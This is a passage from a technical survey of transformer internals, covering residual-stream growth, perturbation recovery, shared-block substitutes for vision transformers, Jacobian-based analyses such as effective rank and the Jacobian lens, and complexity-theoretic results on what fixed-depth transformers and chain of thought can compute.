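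Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics*, give the general relation. Let r be the stream's length, u its direction and F the update that the layers add. Treating depth as continuous time,

du/dt = (1/r) P_u F

where P_u removes the part of F that lies along u. For the same update, a stream that is twice as long turns half as fast.

Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, found this growth in DINOv2, a vision transformer that learns from images without labels. They concluded that it rules out convergence in the ordinary sense, so they studied the states' directions instead. The cosine between each layer's state and the final state rose towards 1 along an S-shaped curve, which they interpreted as convergence to a fixed direction. However, the cosine must reach 1 at the last layer because it compares the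 final state with itself there. They also fitted a single linear map to the normalised states at all depths and found eigenvalues just inside the unit circle. Since normalisation gives every state a length of 1, the fit could hardly have produced an eigenvalue well above 1.

The change in angle still affects the model's computation, because each layer works on a normalised copy of the stream. In the example above, the disturbance in that copy shrinks to about a tenth of its original size relative to the rest. But growth of the stream dilutes everything earlier layers wrote and does not move the stream toward any particular final state. To distinguish dilution from attraction, an experimenter can measure the distance between the unnormalised streams, or compare the final angle with the angle an unchanged disturbance would have produced.

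### Recovery from disturbances

Fernando and Guitchounts disturbed Llama's residual stream by moving it to points on a grid, typically 10 by 10, in the plane of the first two principal components. For each point, they built a full state from the point's two coordinates and the average state, then substituted it for the stream at the input to a chosen layer. States moved at layers 7, 15 and 23 returned closer to the normal path than states moved at layer 0 or 31. Their abstract places the attractor-like behaviour in the "lower layers", but layers 7 to 23 cover the middle half of the model. Layer 31 is the last layer, so a state disturbed at its input has only that layer in which to recover.

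The experiment used one short prompt as its baseline, so it cannot show how recovery varies between texts. The disturbances were also much larger than they appear on the grid, because a rebuilt state discards everything about the prompt outside the plane. Even a grid point exactly on the normal path would change the state substantially. An attractor is defined by what happens to nearby states, which this procedure hardly tests. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that the procedure may not represent the response to subtler changes, and suggest adding noise or inserting states from other texts.

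Attention can also produce recovery. If an experimenter disturbs the stream at only one token, the keys and values of earlier tokens are intact, and later layers can copy information from them into the disturbed position. All disturbed runs then receive the same correct information and may become similar for that reason alone. Disturbing every position removes this source of intact information.

Jacobs and colleagues added small random disturbances to DINOv2's states, which is closer to what the definition requires. The average disturbed path bent back towards the original, but they compared only directions, so dilution could account for some or all of the recovery. The results also differed by type of token. For the class token, which gathers information about the whole image, later disturbances had a larger effect on the final direction. For the tokens that represent patches of the image,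 the paper's text and figure caption contradict each other. The text reports a smaller effect for later disturbances, as dilution would predict, while the caption reports a smaller effect when more layers remain, as contraction would predict.

Mudarisov and colleagues looked for attracting directions without following any disturbance. They reduced a layer to a single token and searched for directions u at which

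P_u(Vu + Φ(u)) ≈ 0

where V is a matrix that stands for attention and Φ is the MLP. At such a direction, the layer's update hardly turns the stream. In four models, GPT-2, GPT-2-large, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, one search found 111 candidates. Of these, 91 were saddle-like, 11 repelling and 9 attracting. Another count in the same paper has 116 saddle-like, 16 repelling and 8 attracting candidates out of 140.

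The MLP seems to be partly responsible. With attention alone, 15 of 100 candidates were attracting. Mudarisov and colleagues also found that attention often brought token directions closer together, while the MLP often spread them out again. This fits the earlier caution about clustering proofs, which leave out the MLP.

These counts make it less plausible that layers simply pull states towards a set of concept attractors, but the evidence is indirect. The reduced model ignores all other tokens and treats one layer as if it acted repeatedly. The search also accepts directions where the turning part is up to 5% of the update. Mudarisov and colleagues did not refine these candidates to exact zeros and say the labels should not be read as stability classifications. Saddles are also common in high-dimensional systems, since a single growing direction prevents a point from being an attractor.

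### Refining a prediction without settling

Iterative refinement, a weaker claim than convergence, is the idea that successive layers improve a single prediction instead of each carrying out a different stage of a computation. Some of the evidence comes from the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the model ended there. The tuned lens (Belrose et al., 2023) first applies a linear correction learned for each layer. The resulting predictions often approach the model's final prediction gradually from layer to layer.

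The tuned lens's predictions can move closer to the final prediction from layer to layer even if the prediction has not settled. Any path approaches its own endpoint, and the final prediction is the endpoint only because the model has no more layers. The tuned lens also learns its corrections by matching the final prediction, so part of the agreement comes from fitting the lens. If a prediction has settled, it should stay the same when an experimenter applies the last few layers again to their own output.

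Deleting and swapping layers tests refinement more directly. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad and colleagues (2024) deleted individual layers of language models and swapped neighbouring ones. Without retraining, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. Changes to the middle layers did much less damage than changes to the first and last ones.

This tolerance might suggest that neighbouring layers compute the same function, but small updates are enough to explain it. Let two layers add A(h) and B(h) to the stream. To second order, swapping them changes the result by

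(DB)A − (DA)B

where DA and DB are the Jacobians of A and B. If each update is about a tenth of the stream's length, and each Jacobian has a size of about 0.1, the difference is at most about 2% of the stream. A and B can be completely different functions.

Mudarisov and colleagues illustrate this with attention and MLPs, which compute different things. In 18 layers of GPT-2-large, they fed the MLP the residual stream from before attention. They chose the layers whose MLPs responded least to this change, and the model's loss rose by only 0.02. The same change in just four of the most sensitive layers raised the loss by 0.29.

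Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found that layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models contribute much less to the residual stream than those in the first half, and that skipping these later layers has less effect on subsequent computation. This is consistent with gradual refinement. But a procedure that repeats until it reaches an answer should take longer on problems that require more reasoning steps, and they found no evidence that the models used more of their depth on such problems.

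Jacobs and colleagues ran a stricter test on DINOv2 by replacing some layers with copies of others. They first divided the model into groups of consecutive layers with similar states. Replacing up to three layers with copies from the same group preserved accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset, but accuracy collapsed when the copies came from a different group. This shows that a layer's function matters. However, layers in the same group are also closer together in depth, which could explain the difference. Comparing replacements at equal distances would show whether the group boundaries themselves matter. Deleting the same layers instead of replacing them would show whether the copies contribute to accuracy.

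### Replacing layers with a shared block

The block-recurrent hypothesis of Jacobs and colleagues holds that a small number of blocks, each applied several times in a row, can reproduce the states of a trained vision transformer at every layer. They tested it on the 12-layer Base version of DINOv2 by building a substitute model:

1. They computed the cosine similarity between the states at every pair of layers and divided the layers into consecutive groups with the greatest internal similarity. With two groups, the division was layers 1–7 and 8–12. With three, it was 1–7, 8–10 and 11–12.
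2. They trained one block for each group and applied it once for every layer in the group. The training compared the substitute's state with the original's after every layer, not just at the end.
3. They joined the blocks and trained the whole substitute on its own successive states, so that it learned to cope with its own errors.

They then measured how well simple classifiers could use the final states. Segmentation, in which the model labels every part of an image, tests whether the states of individual patches are accurate.

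| Model | Classification accuracy (%) | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| Two shared blocks | 81.2 | 39.6 |
| Three shared blocks | 83.0 | 43.0 |
| Four shared blocks | 83.2 | 43.6 |
| DINOv2 Small | 80.9 | 44.6 |
| DINOv2 Base (the original) | 84.5 | 47.5 |

Two blocks recover 96% of the original model's classification accuracy, and three recover 98%. For segmentation, they recover about 83% and 91%, and even four blocks score below the smaller DINOv2 model. The substitute preserves the details of each patch less well than the information needed to classify an image.

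Different functions can produce the same sequence of states, so a good substitute does not prove that the original is recurrent. Suppose one layer adds 1 to its input and the next adds 2. Starting from 1, the states are 1, 2 and 4. A shared block that doubles its input produces the same states, but a disturbance of 0.1 to the starting value stays at 0.1 in the original and grows to 0.4 in the substitute. Matching the original on many different inputs rules out most such coincidences; here, doubling fails from a starting value of 3. Even then, the match constrains the substitute only near the states that real images produce, and a fixed point may lie elsewhere.

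The blocks in the published results also vary between uses. Each contains a small network that rescales the block's attention, MLP and output according to the layer's position. Jacobs and colleagues point out that this makes the substitute non-autonomous. Adding the rescaling raised accuracy from 72.7% to 75.2% at an intermediate stage of development, so most of the performance at that stage did not depend on it. But the rescaling would have to be removed before searching the substitute for fixed points.

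In smaller experiments, Jacobs and colleagues found that shared blocks reproduced the states of untrained vision transformers better than those of trained ones. The layers of an untrained network have separate random weights and have learned no common computation, so a close match to a network's states is weak evidence of learned recurrence. The results of replacing individual layers are more informative, as is the finding that grouping layers by similarity often worked better than grouping them at random.

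Training also affects the result. Stochastic depth, which randomly skips layers during training, made the layers' states more similar and the substitutes more accurate. A network trained this way has to function when any given layer is missing, which may encourage neighbouring layers to do similar work. When another network began to overfit its training images, the substitutes became less accurate.

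Jacobs and colleagues tested only vision models, so their figures may not hold for language models. The middle layers that Lad and colleagues found easy to delete or swap are the most promising candidates for a shared block, while the first and last layers would probably need their own blocks. A convincing test on a language model would omit the rescaling by position, include an untrained model for comparison, and apply the same disturbances to the original and the substitute. If both responded alike, an analyst could look for fixed points in the substitute and check the resulting predictions on the original.

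## Linearising transformer blocks without a fixed point

A layer has a Jacobian at every state, whether or not that state is a fixed point. An analyst can therefore still use matrices to follow small disturbances through a transformer, taking the states that a particular prompt produces as the reference. Let h*ₗ be the residual stream at layer l, at all token positions, and fₗ the layer's update. If an experimenter adds a small disturbance δₗ, the next state is approximately

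h*ₗ + fₗ(h*ₗ) + Jₗδₗ, where Jₗ = I + ∂fₗ/∂h, evaluated at h*ₗ

At a fixed point, fₗ(h*ₗ) would be zero. Here it remains as a constant term, the step that the layer takes without any disturbance. Subtracting the undisturbed path removes it:

δₗ₊₁ ≈ Jₗδₗ

Without a fixed point, δ is the distance from a reference point that moves. It can show whether two nearby paths approach each other, but not where they lead.

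The matrix also changes from layer to layer and from prompt to prompt. Instead of taking powers of one matrix, the analyst has to multiply k different ones:

δₗ₊ₖ ≈ Jₗ₊ₖ₋₁ ⋯ Jₗ₊₁ Jₗ δₗ

For 1,000 tokens with 4,096 numbers each, each Jacobian J has about 17 trillion entries. Automatic differentiation can multiply a vector by J or its transpose without storing J, and repeatedly alternating the two products finds the disturbance that grows most. To check that a disturbance is small enough for the linear approximation, the analyst can halve it and see whether the model's response also halves.

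### Why single-layer eigenvalues do not settle stability

Suppose one layer has the Jacobian A and the next has its transpose:

A = [0.5  2; 0  0.5] and Aᵀ = [0.5  0; 2  0.5]

Both have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue, which at a fixed point would mean that disturbances die out. Applying A ten times does shrink every disturbance to at most 4% of its size. But one application of A followed by one of Aᵀ gives

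AᵀA = [0.25  1; 1  4.25]

with eigenvalues of about 4.49 and 0.014. Ten layers that alternate between A and Aᵀ can amplify a disturbance about 1,800-fold. A stretches some disturbances before they decay, and Aᵀ stretches the result again.

Conversely, layers that each have an eigenvalue above 1 can combine into a map that shrinks every vector. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and divides the second by ten, and the next divides the first by ten and doubles the second. Each layer has an eigenvalue of 2, but together they shrink every vector to a fifth of its length.

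The singular values of the whole product settle the matter. The largest is the greatest factor by which any small disturbance can grow between the first layer and the last. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, convert singular values into average growth rates per layer, called finite-time Lyapunov exponents:

χᵢ = (1/T) ln sᵢ

where T is the number of layers and sᵢ a singular value of their product. For A followed by Aᵀ, the largest exponent is about 0.75, which means growth by a factor of 2.1 per layer. The usual Lyapunov exponent is the limit as T grows without bound. A transformer has no such limit, so even the product describes only the layers that exist.

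Because the residual stream usually gets longer too, the analyst should report a disturbance's growth both in absolute terms and relative to the stream.

### Jacobians of three trained language models

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They recorded the last token's state in 1,000 samples of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. For OLMo they also analysed two earlier checkpoints, one of them from before any training.

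Running each block on the last token alone makes the calculation manageable. With only one token to attend to, the attention weight is always 1. The resulting Jacobians are exact for this reduced block, but they omit the influence of earlier tokens and any change in what the last token attends to. The product of the Jacobians therefore differs from the derivative of the full model on the same text.

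The layers' Jacobians differed in how far they were from normal. One measure, self-alignment, compares the 64 input directions that a layer amplifies most with the 64 output directions it maps them to. It is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions. In Llama it rose from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29, so early layers were strongly non-normal and late ones were closer to symmetric.

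Much of this symmetry comes from the skip connection, which contributes the identity matrix to every Jacobian. When Fernando and Guitchounts subtracted the identity, self-alignment stayed below about 0.20 at every layer. The rest of the Jacobian in late layers is therefore still non-normal, but it is smaller relative to the identity.

### The collapse in effective rank

To see how many directions matter over the whole stack, Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians and calculated the effective rank of the product:

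effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = sᵢ²/Σ sⱼ²

If ten singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is 10. In Llama, it fell from about 436 for the last layer alone to 6.7 for all 32 layers. They interpret this to mean that only about seven of 4,096 directions "survive end-to-end", but a low effective rank shows only that a few directions are much stronger than the others, either because those few grow or because the others shrink. If one singular value is 10 and nine are 1, for example, the effective rank is only about 1.6, although nine directions pass through at full size.

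Convergence to an attractor requires disturbances to shrink, and a low effective rank does not show that they do. For example, a stack of blocks that amplifies seven directions a thousandfold and leaves the rest unchanged has a low effective rank, but it pushes nearby states apart along those seven directions.

Fernando and Guitchounts next tested whether non-normality causes the collapse. They used the Schur decomposition, which writes each Jacobian as

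J = Q(Λ + N)Q*

where Q is a unitary matrix (a complex version of a rotation), Q* is its inverse, Λ contains the eigenvalues and N has entries only above the diagonal. Setting N to zero makes the matrix normal without changing its eigenvalues. In the two-layer example, A is already in this form with N = [0  2; 0  0]. Without N, both layers simply halve every disturbance, and the growth disappears.

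| Trained model | Self-alignment: early, middle and late layers | Effective rank of the product | Effective rank with N removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07, 0.30, 0.56 | 7.1 | 45.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.43, 0.65, 0.86 | 55.5 | 314 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005, 0.06, 0.66 | 5.9 | 39.3 |

Removing N raised the effective rank about sixfold in all three models, and doubling N in Llama lowered it to 2.5. Replacing N with random numbers of the same total size raised Llama's effective rank to 216, so the collapse depends on how training arranged the non-normality, not just on its amount. Llama's effective rank with N removed was 45, still well below 216, which suggests that the eigenvalues and their arrangement across layers also concentrate the effect in a few directions.

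Untrained OLMo showed no comparable collapse. Its full product had an effective rank of about 326, roughly eight times the trained value of about 42, and changing N made little difference. Fernando and Guitchounts describe the trained value as two orders of magnitude below initialisation, but that holds only when it is compared with the 4,006 they found for a single untrained layer.

The true difference may be larger because, to save computation, the matrices were multiplied using only 512 singular values, which capped the effective rank of every product at 512. This limit also applied to Llama's single-layer value of 436. The value of 4,006 came from a full decomposition and is not comparable with either figure.

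### Average matrices and individual ones

The eigenvalues, self-alignment and Schur test results describe Jacobians averaged over 1,000 samples, while the condition numbers describe individual Jacobians. The condition number is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest. In Llama, its median was around a million in the early layers, between 100 and 1,000 in the middle layers, and between 100,000 and a million in the late layers.

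Fernando and Guitchounts do not say which kind they multiplied to get the fall from 436 to 6.7. In the Schur test, the unaltered products have effective ranks of 7.1 for Llama and 55.5 for OLMo, compared with 6.7 and about 42 in the main analysis.

An average Jacobian can behave unlike any of the matrices that went into it. If one prompt's Jacobian doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and another prompt's does the reverse, both have a condition number of 4. Their average multiplies both coordinates by 1.25 and has a condition number of 1. Ostrow and colleagues compared 768 individual Jacobians with their average in each of four language models and found that the average had visibly different singular values. To learn how disturbances grow on real prompts, one should multiply the Jacobians along each prompt's path before summarising the results.

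### Complex eigenvalues and rotation

About 98% of the eigenvalues in all three models were complex. Complex eigenvalues correspond to rotation, so Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that trained transformers route information through rotating modes at every depth.

A random matrix would have nearly the same share of complex eigenvalues. Edelman and colleagues showed in 1994 that a real n × n matrix of independent Gaussian entries has on average about √(2n/π) real eigenvalues. For n = 4,096 that is about 51, so almost 99% are complex. Adding the identity for the skip connection shifts every eigenvalue by 1, which doesn't change its imaginary part. If anything, the trained models have slightly more real eigenvalues than a random matrix.

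The count also ignores the size of the rotation, since it includes every eigenvalue whose imaginary part exceeds one millionth. An eigenvalue of 1 + 0.001i turns a disturbance by 0.001 radians per layer, which adds up to less than two degrees over 32 layers, even if every layer turns it in the same plane. A better test would compare the distribution of angles with those of an untrained model and of random matrices with the same singular values.

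Low self-alignment is not evidence of rotation. A pure rotation is a normal matrix, and its condition number is 1 because it preserves all lengths. Llama's early layers, which Fernando and Guitchounts call "near-pure rotators", have condition numbers around a million and are the least normal in the model. The evidence for non-normality is much stronger than the evidence for rotation.

### The detached Jacobian

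A different linearisation aims to reproduce the model's output instead of its response to disturbances. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, runs a model on one text and then treats certain quantities as constants when taking derivatives: the scale factor in each normalisation, the nonlinear part of each activation function and the attention weights. What remains is linear in the input vectors and has no constant term:

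y* = Σᵢ Jᵢ⁺ xᵢ*

where xᵢ* is the embedding of token i, y* the final vector from which the model predicts the next token, and Jᵢ⁺ the detached Jacobian for that token. In 32-bit arithmetic the relative error was around one part in a million. Golden demonstrated the method on six model families, including a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters.

The detached Jacobian of a normalisation reproduces the output at the input where it was computed, but it can mispredict how the output changes. For a normalisation that divides a vector by its length, the vector x = (3, 4) has length 5, so the output is (0.6, 0.8). The detached Jacobian treats the 5 as a constant and multiplies x by 1/5, which gives the exact output. If x doubles to (6, 8), the true output is unchanged, but the same detached Jacobian gives (1.2, 1.6). The ordinary Jacobian correctly predicts no change, but multiplying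 it by the original x gives zero, because the entire output is in the constant term of the linear approximation.

The detached Jacobian is therefore unsuitable for studying stability, and Golden acknowledges that it is accurate only at the input used to compute it. Exact reconstruction is also a weak test, since infinitely many matrices, including some of rank 1, turn one vector into another. The detached Jacobian is more informative than an arbitrary one of these matrices because it comes from the model's own weights. For the input "The bridge out of Marin is the", its main output directions corresponded to words about bridges and local geography, including the Golden Gate Bridge.

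### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens averages over many texts to find out which words an internal state tends to make a model produce. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, computed the derivative of the final layer's state, at the current and all later tokens, with respect to the state h at layer l. They averaged it over positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix per layer, J̄ₗ. The readout is

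softmax(W · Norm(J̄ₗh))

where W is the model's output matrix. Setting J̄ₗ to the identity gives the logit lens.

Hernandez and colleagues (2023) had already averaged Jacobians over a handful of examples to build a linear map for a single factual relation, as Gurnee and colleagues recount. The map for "plays the instrument" turns the model's representation of Miles Davis into that of a trumpet. Each map applies one relation to many subjects, whereas the lens uses the same matrix for every context.

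The lens multiplies the whole state by J̄ₗ, although a derivative describes only small changes. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, justify this by showing that if the states follow a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best linear fit. Without that assumption, the two can differ greatly. For example, if the output is h³ and h is always −1 or 1, then h³ = h at both points and the best linear fit has slope 1, but the derivative 3h² is 3 at both. Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer states are far from Gaussian. In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the errors from this assumption and from nonlinearity both decreased towards the final layer, which may explain why the lens works poorly in early layers.

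The best linear fit also has a constant term, which the lens omits. The omission shifts every state's readout at a given layer by the same vector before normalisation, so it affects the differences between two states' readouts less than the ranking of words for one state.

Averaging also favours some effects over others. In the analysis by Ostrow and colleagues, a direction stands out in the lens if its effect is large, persists over later tokens and is similar in different contexts. An effect that is positive in half of all contexts and equally negative in the other half cancels out, however strong it is. They confirmed the predicted ordering of directions in small transformers trained on artificial sequences, but not in language models. They call a direction autonomous if it has the same effect in every context, and suggest that transformers could be studied much like recurrent networks.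 But fixed-point analysis requires a system that is autonomous in a different sense, with the same map applied at every step. A transformer's map can still differ from layer to layer when a direction's effect is consistent across prompts.

### Evidence from interventions

The readouts alone are weak evidence, because a plausible list of words may not reflect what the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested them by changing the states. Each word has a lens vector, the direction in the residual stream associated with producing that word. The lens showed "spider" in intermediate layers for the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". When they swapped the state's components along the vectors for "spider" and "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the intended answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5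 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

They also built representations of the unspoken intermediate concepts without using the lens, and split each into a part made up of a few lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 10–15% of the variance, but exchanging it changed the answer in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they held the lens components at their original values, exchanging the remainder changed the answer in only 6% of cases. This is good evidence that the lens finds directions that the models use in this kind of reasoning.

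The lens has limits, many of which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. It can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, it does not show how concepts relate, and its readouts are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the model. Swapping one country, animal, month or number for another worked in only 76 of 192 trials across 16 kinds of question, and in 101 at double strength.

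Results from other models are mixed. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) finds the lens more useful for reading Minerva-7B's states than for changing its behaviour, although the intervention test had only 25 prompts. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses lens readouts to predict when a model will emit a particular marker. The median AUC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) across four benchmarks was 0.531 with Anthropic's readout and 0.717 with an extended word list, so success depended heavily on which words the analyst looked for.

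### A switch between two outcomes

Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows behaviour that no single linear map can reproduce. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the state moved smoothly from one country's state to the other's as the mixture changed. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country's state until the mixture reached a threshold, then switched abruptly to the other's. The switch was about equally sharp in all later layers.

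This experiment resembles the test suggested earlier for concept attractors, which starts a state halfway between two concepts. It is better evidence of convergence than clusters in a plot, because intermediate inputs ended up near one of two outcomes. But it measures only position along the line between the two countries' states, and those states change from layer to layer. The result therefore shows nearby paths joining one of the two countries' paths through the layers, which does not require a fixed point. An average Jacobian would miss the switch between outcomes because it combines the very high sensitivity near the threshold with the low sensitivity elsewhere.

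### Which tool answers which question

The last two questions in the table have no answer for a standard stack of layers. For a transformer that reuses a block, the analyst can answer them by taking the block's Jacobian at a fixed point.

| Question | Tool | Where the answer holds |
|---|---|---|
| How does one layer change a small disturbance? | Jacobian at the visited state | One layer, near one prompt's state |
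| Which small disturbances grow most by the last layer? | Singular values and vectors of the product | The existing layers, near one prompt's path |
| How do the input tokens' vectors add up to this output? | Detached Jacobian | One input exactly |
| Which words does a state tend to make more likely? | Jacobian lens | On average over many contexts |
| Which object goes with a subject? | Relation-specific linear map | One relation, over many subjects |
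| At which state can the system come to rest? | Fixed point | As long as the map and input stay the same |
| How long does the system remember a small disturbance once it has settled? | Eigenvalues at the fixed point | Near that fixed point, over any number of steps |

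## Chain of thought as recurrence through written tokens

A transformer that answers immediately can perform only as many sequential steps as it has layers, however long the question is. Chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes and reads back before answering, adds steps because each written token goes back in at the first layer and passes through every layer.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

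Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, made the limit precise by comparing transformers with circuits of simple logic gates. A circuit accepts inputs of one length only, so solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for each length n. The class TC⁰ contains the problems for which such a family exists under three restrictions:

- The depth, meaning the longest chain of gates from input to output, is the same for every n.
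- The number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³.
- Each gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a threshold. It can have any number of inputs.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if each number inside it has at most a constant times log n bits of precision, where n is the input length. That is enough to store a position in the text. TC⁰ is the class of problems solvable by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with majority gates. One majority gate can decide whether most of a million bits are 1, so constant depth still allows a great deal of counting.

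The exact complexity class depends on the precision and rounding assumed. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to far higher precision than transformers use in practice. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes a fixed number of bits and rounding after every addition. Under these assumptions, a transformer falls into a smaller class, AC⁰, and cannot tell whether a sufficiently long string contains an odd or even number of 1s.

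All these bounds concern what happens as n grows. As Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge, a real model could still solve a hard problem on short inputs.

### Tracking a shuffle of five objects

The standard example of a problem that seems to lie outside TC⁰ is keeping track of a shuffle. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) describes a text that lists swaps of five numbered balls, followed by a question about where ball 5 is. Tracking variables in a program or pieces on a chessboard can involve the same problem. The 120 rearrangements of five objects form the group S₅, and finding the combined result of a sequence of them is the S₅ word problem.

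In the notation of Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, the move 42315 sends the object in first place to fourth place, leaves the second and third where they are, sends the fourth to first place and leaves the fifth. Four moves, starting from ABCDE, give:

| Move | Order after the move |
|---|---|
| 42315 | DBCAE |
| 12534 | DBAEC |
| 21345 | BDAEC |
| 32145 | ADBEC |

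A recurrent network can work through this table with one update per move. No fixed-depth transformer can do so for arbitrarily long shuffles of five objects unless TC⁰ = NC¹. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with polynomial size and a depth proportional to log n. Barrington showed in 1986 that the S₅ word problem is as hard as any problem in NC¹, so if it were in TC⁰, all of NC¹ would be too. Complexity theorists widely believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

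### Shortcuts inside a single pass

A model can combine four moves in two rounds. The first two moves together amount to 32514 and the last two to 23145. Neither result depends on the other, so the model can compute both in the first round. The second round combines them into 13524, which turns ABCDE into ADBEC. Each round halves the number of remaining moves, so 1,000 moves take 10 rounds. If a round used three layers, a 32-layer model could combine up to 1,024 moves.

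This procedure is an associative scan. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proved that it works for every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. The number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the input length.

Many automata have a constant-depth shortcut. For example, a transformer can decide whether a string has an odd number of 1s by using attention to average the whole string in one step and the MLP to convert the result to odd or even. Liu and colleagues proved that a constant number of layers is enough to simulate any automaton that can be built from counters that wrap around and memory cells that an input can reset. This includes automata that track shuffles of four objects but not those that track shuffles of five, for which a constant-depth shortcut would again imply TC⁰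 = NC¹.

Liu and colleagues also trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. On every automaton, including S₅, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy. This is consistent with the theory, because 100 moves need only about seven rounds. But on the odd-or-even task, the shortcuts lost accuracy when the share of 1s differed from that in training, and accuracy fell sharply on longer strings. It stayed at 100% for a recurrent network and for a transformer that was trained to write out its intermediate states and had its attention biased towards recent tokens.

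Li, Guo and Andreas tested how trained models track a shuffle by training simple classifiers to read the current order from each layer, and by replacing internal vectors with those from a different shuffle. By layer 5, a model that followed the moves one at a time would have the order after five moves, whereas a model that used a scan would have the order after about 32. The models used a scan, in some cases after working out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the orders. The researchers found no evidence of step-by-step simulation. Within one pass, then, the models' vectors summarise longer and longer stretches of moves instead of storing a current order that is repeatedly updated, so anyone searching for such a state would be looking for the wrong thing.

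### How written steps add depth

Each token a model writes carries a result from its last layer back to its first. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, use this to simulate any finite automaton. Their transformer reads all n inputs, then writes the state the automaton would be in after each one. At every step, the latest token is the previous state, attention retrieves the next input, and the feed-forward network looks up the new state. For a shuffle, the model would write the right-hand column of the table above, computing only one move in each pass.

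The gain depends on how the number of written steps grows with the input length n:

| Number of written steps | What a transformer of fixed depth can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Little or nothing more |
| Proportional to n | Everything a finite automaton can do, including S₅ |
| A power of n | Every problem that an ordinary algorithm solves in polynomial time |

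Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2023 that a model with a logarithmic chain can solve only problems that are solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory. Li, Liu and colleagues proved a tighter limit for models with simpler arithmetic, which stay within TC⁰. In their proof, a circuit examines every possible chain in parallel and selects the one in which each token is what the model would have written. If a model writes ten tokens, each 0 or 1, there are 1,024 possible chains. With log₂ n tokens there are only n chains, but with n tokens there are 2ⁿ, which is far too many to examine.

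They also proved that T written steps are enough to simulate any circuit with T gates. Each step computes one gate and writes down its value, which later steps can read. This construction stores the circuit in the position embeddings, so it needs a different model for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses one model for all input lengths, but it assumes a modified form of normalisation and attention that picks out exact matches.

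Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, obtained similar results for two kinds of ordinary mathematics, arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations. They worked modulo a prime to keep the set of numbers finite. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial size can answer such problems directly at every length. But a transformer with at most five layers can write out correct derivations in the usual notation. Feng and colleagues attribute this to "effective depth", which grows with the length of the derivation.

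They also show that a recurrent network of constant size cannot produce the same derivations as such a transformer. Each line of a derivation copies the unchanged parts of the previous line. The transformer can look back at that line to copy them, but the recurrent network would have to hold them in a state of constant size, and there is no limit on how long a line can be.

### What training finds

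These theorems show that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal say explicitly that their constructions do not imply that a transformer can learn to use its intermediate steps well. One part of the 2023 construction illustrates the gap. To retrieve input number q, attention compares vectors of the form

φ(x) = (x, 1, −x, −1)/√(2x² + 2)

The dot product of φ(q) and φ(k) is exactly 1 only if q = k, but it is about 0.999999995 for q = 100 and k = 101. The proof assumes attention that selects the exact maximum. Softmax attention would need extremely large weights to distinguish between these two positions, so a trained model would probably retrieve its inputs some other way.

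In experiments, transformers have done better with written steps than with direct answers. Li, Liu and colleagues trained shallow transformers to predict where one object ends up after a series of S₅ moves. Without a chain, accuracy was mostly around 20%, the same as guessing one of five places. With the intermediate results as a chain, the models learned the task. A third group of models received the same results as extra training labels but could not read them back, and these models did not solve the task well either. The benefit therefore came from reading the results, not just from more detailed supervision. One weakness is that the researchers gave the model each correct earlier step when testing the chain, so the reported accuracy is the chance of getting every step right under that condition.

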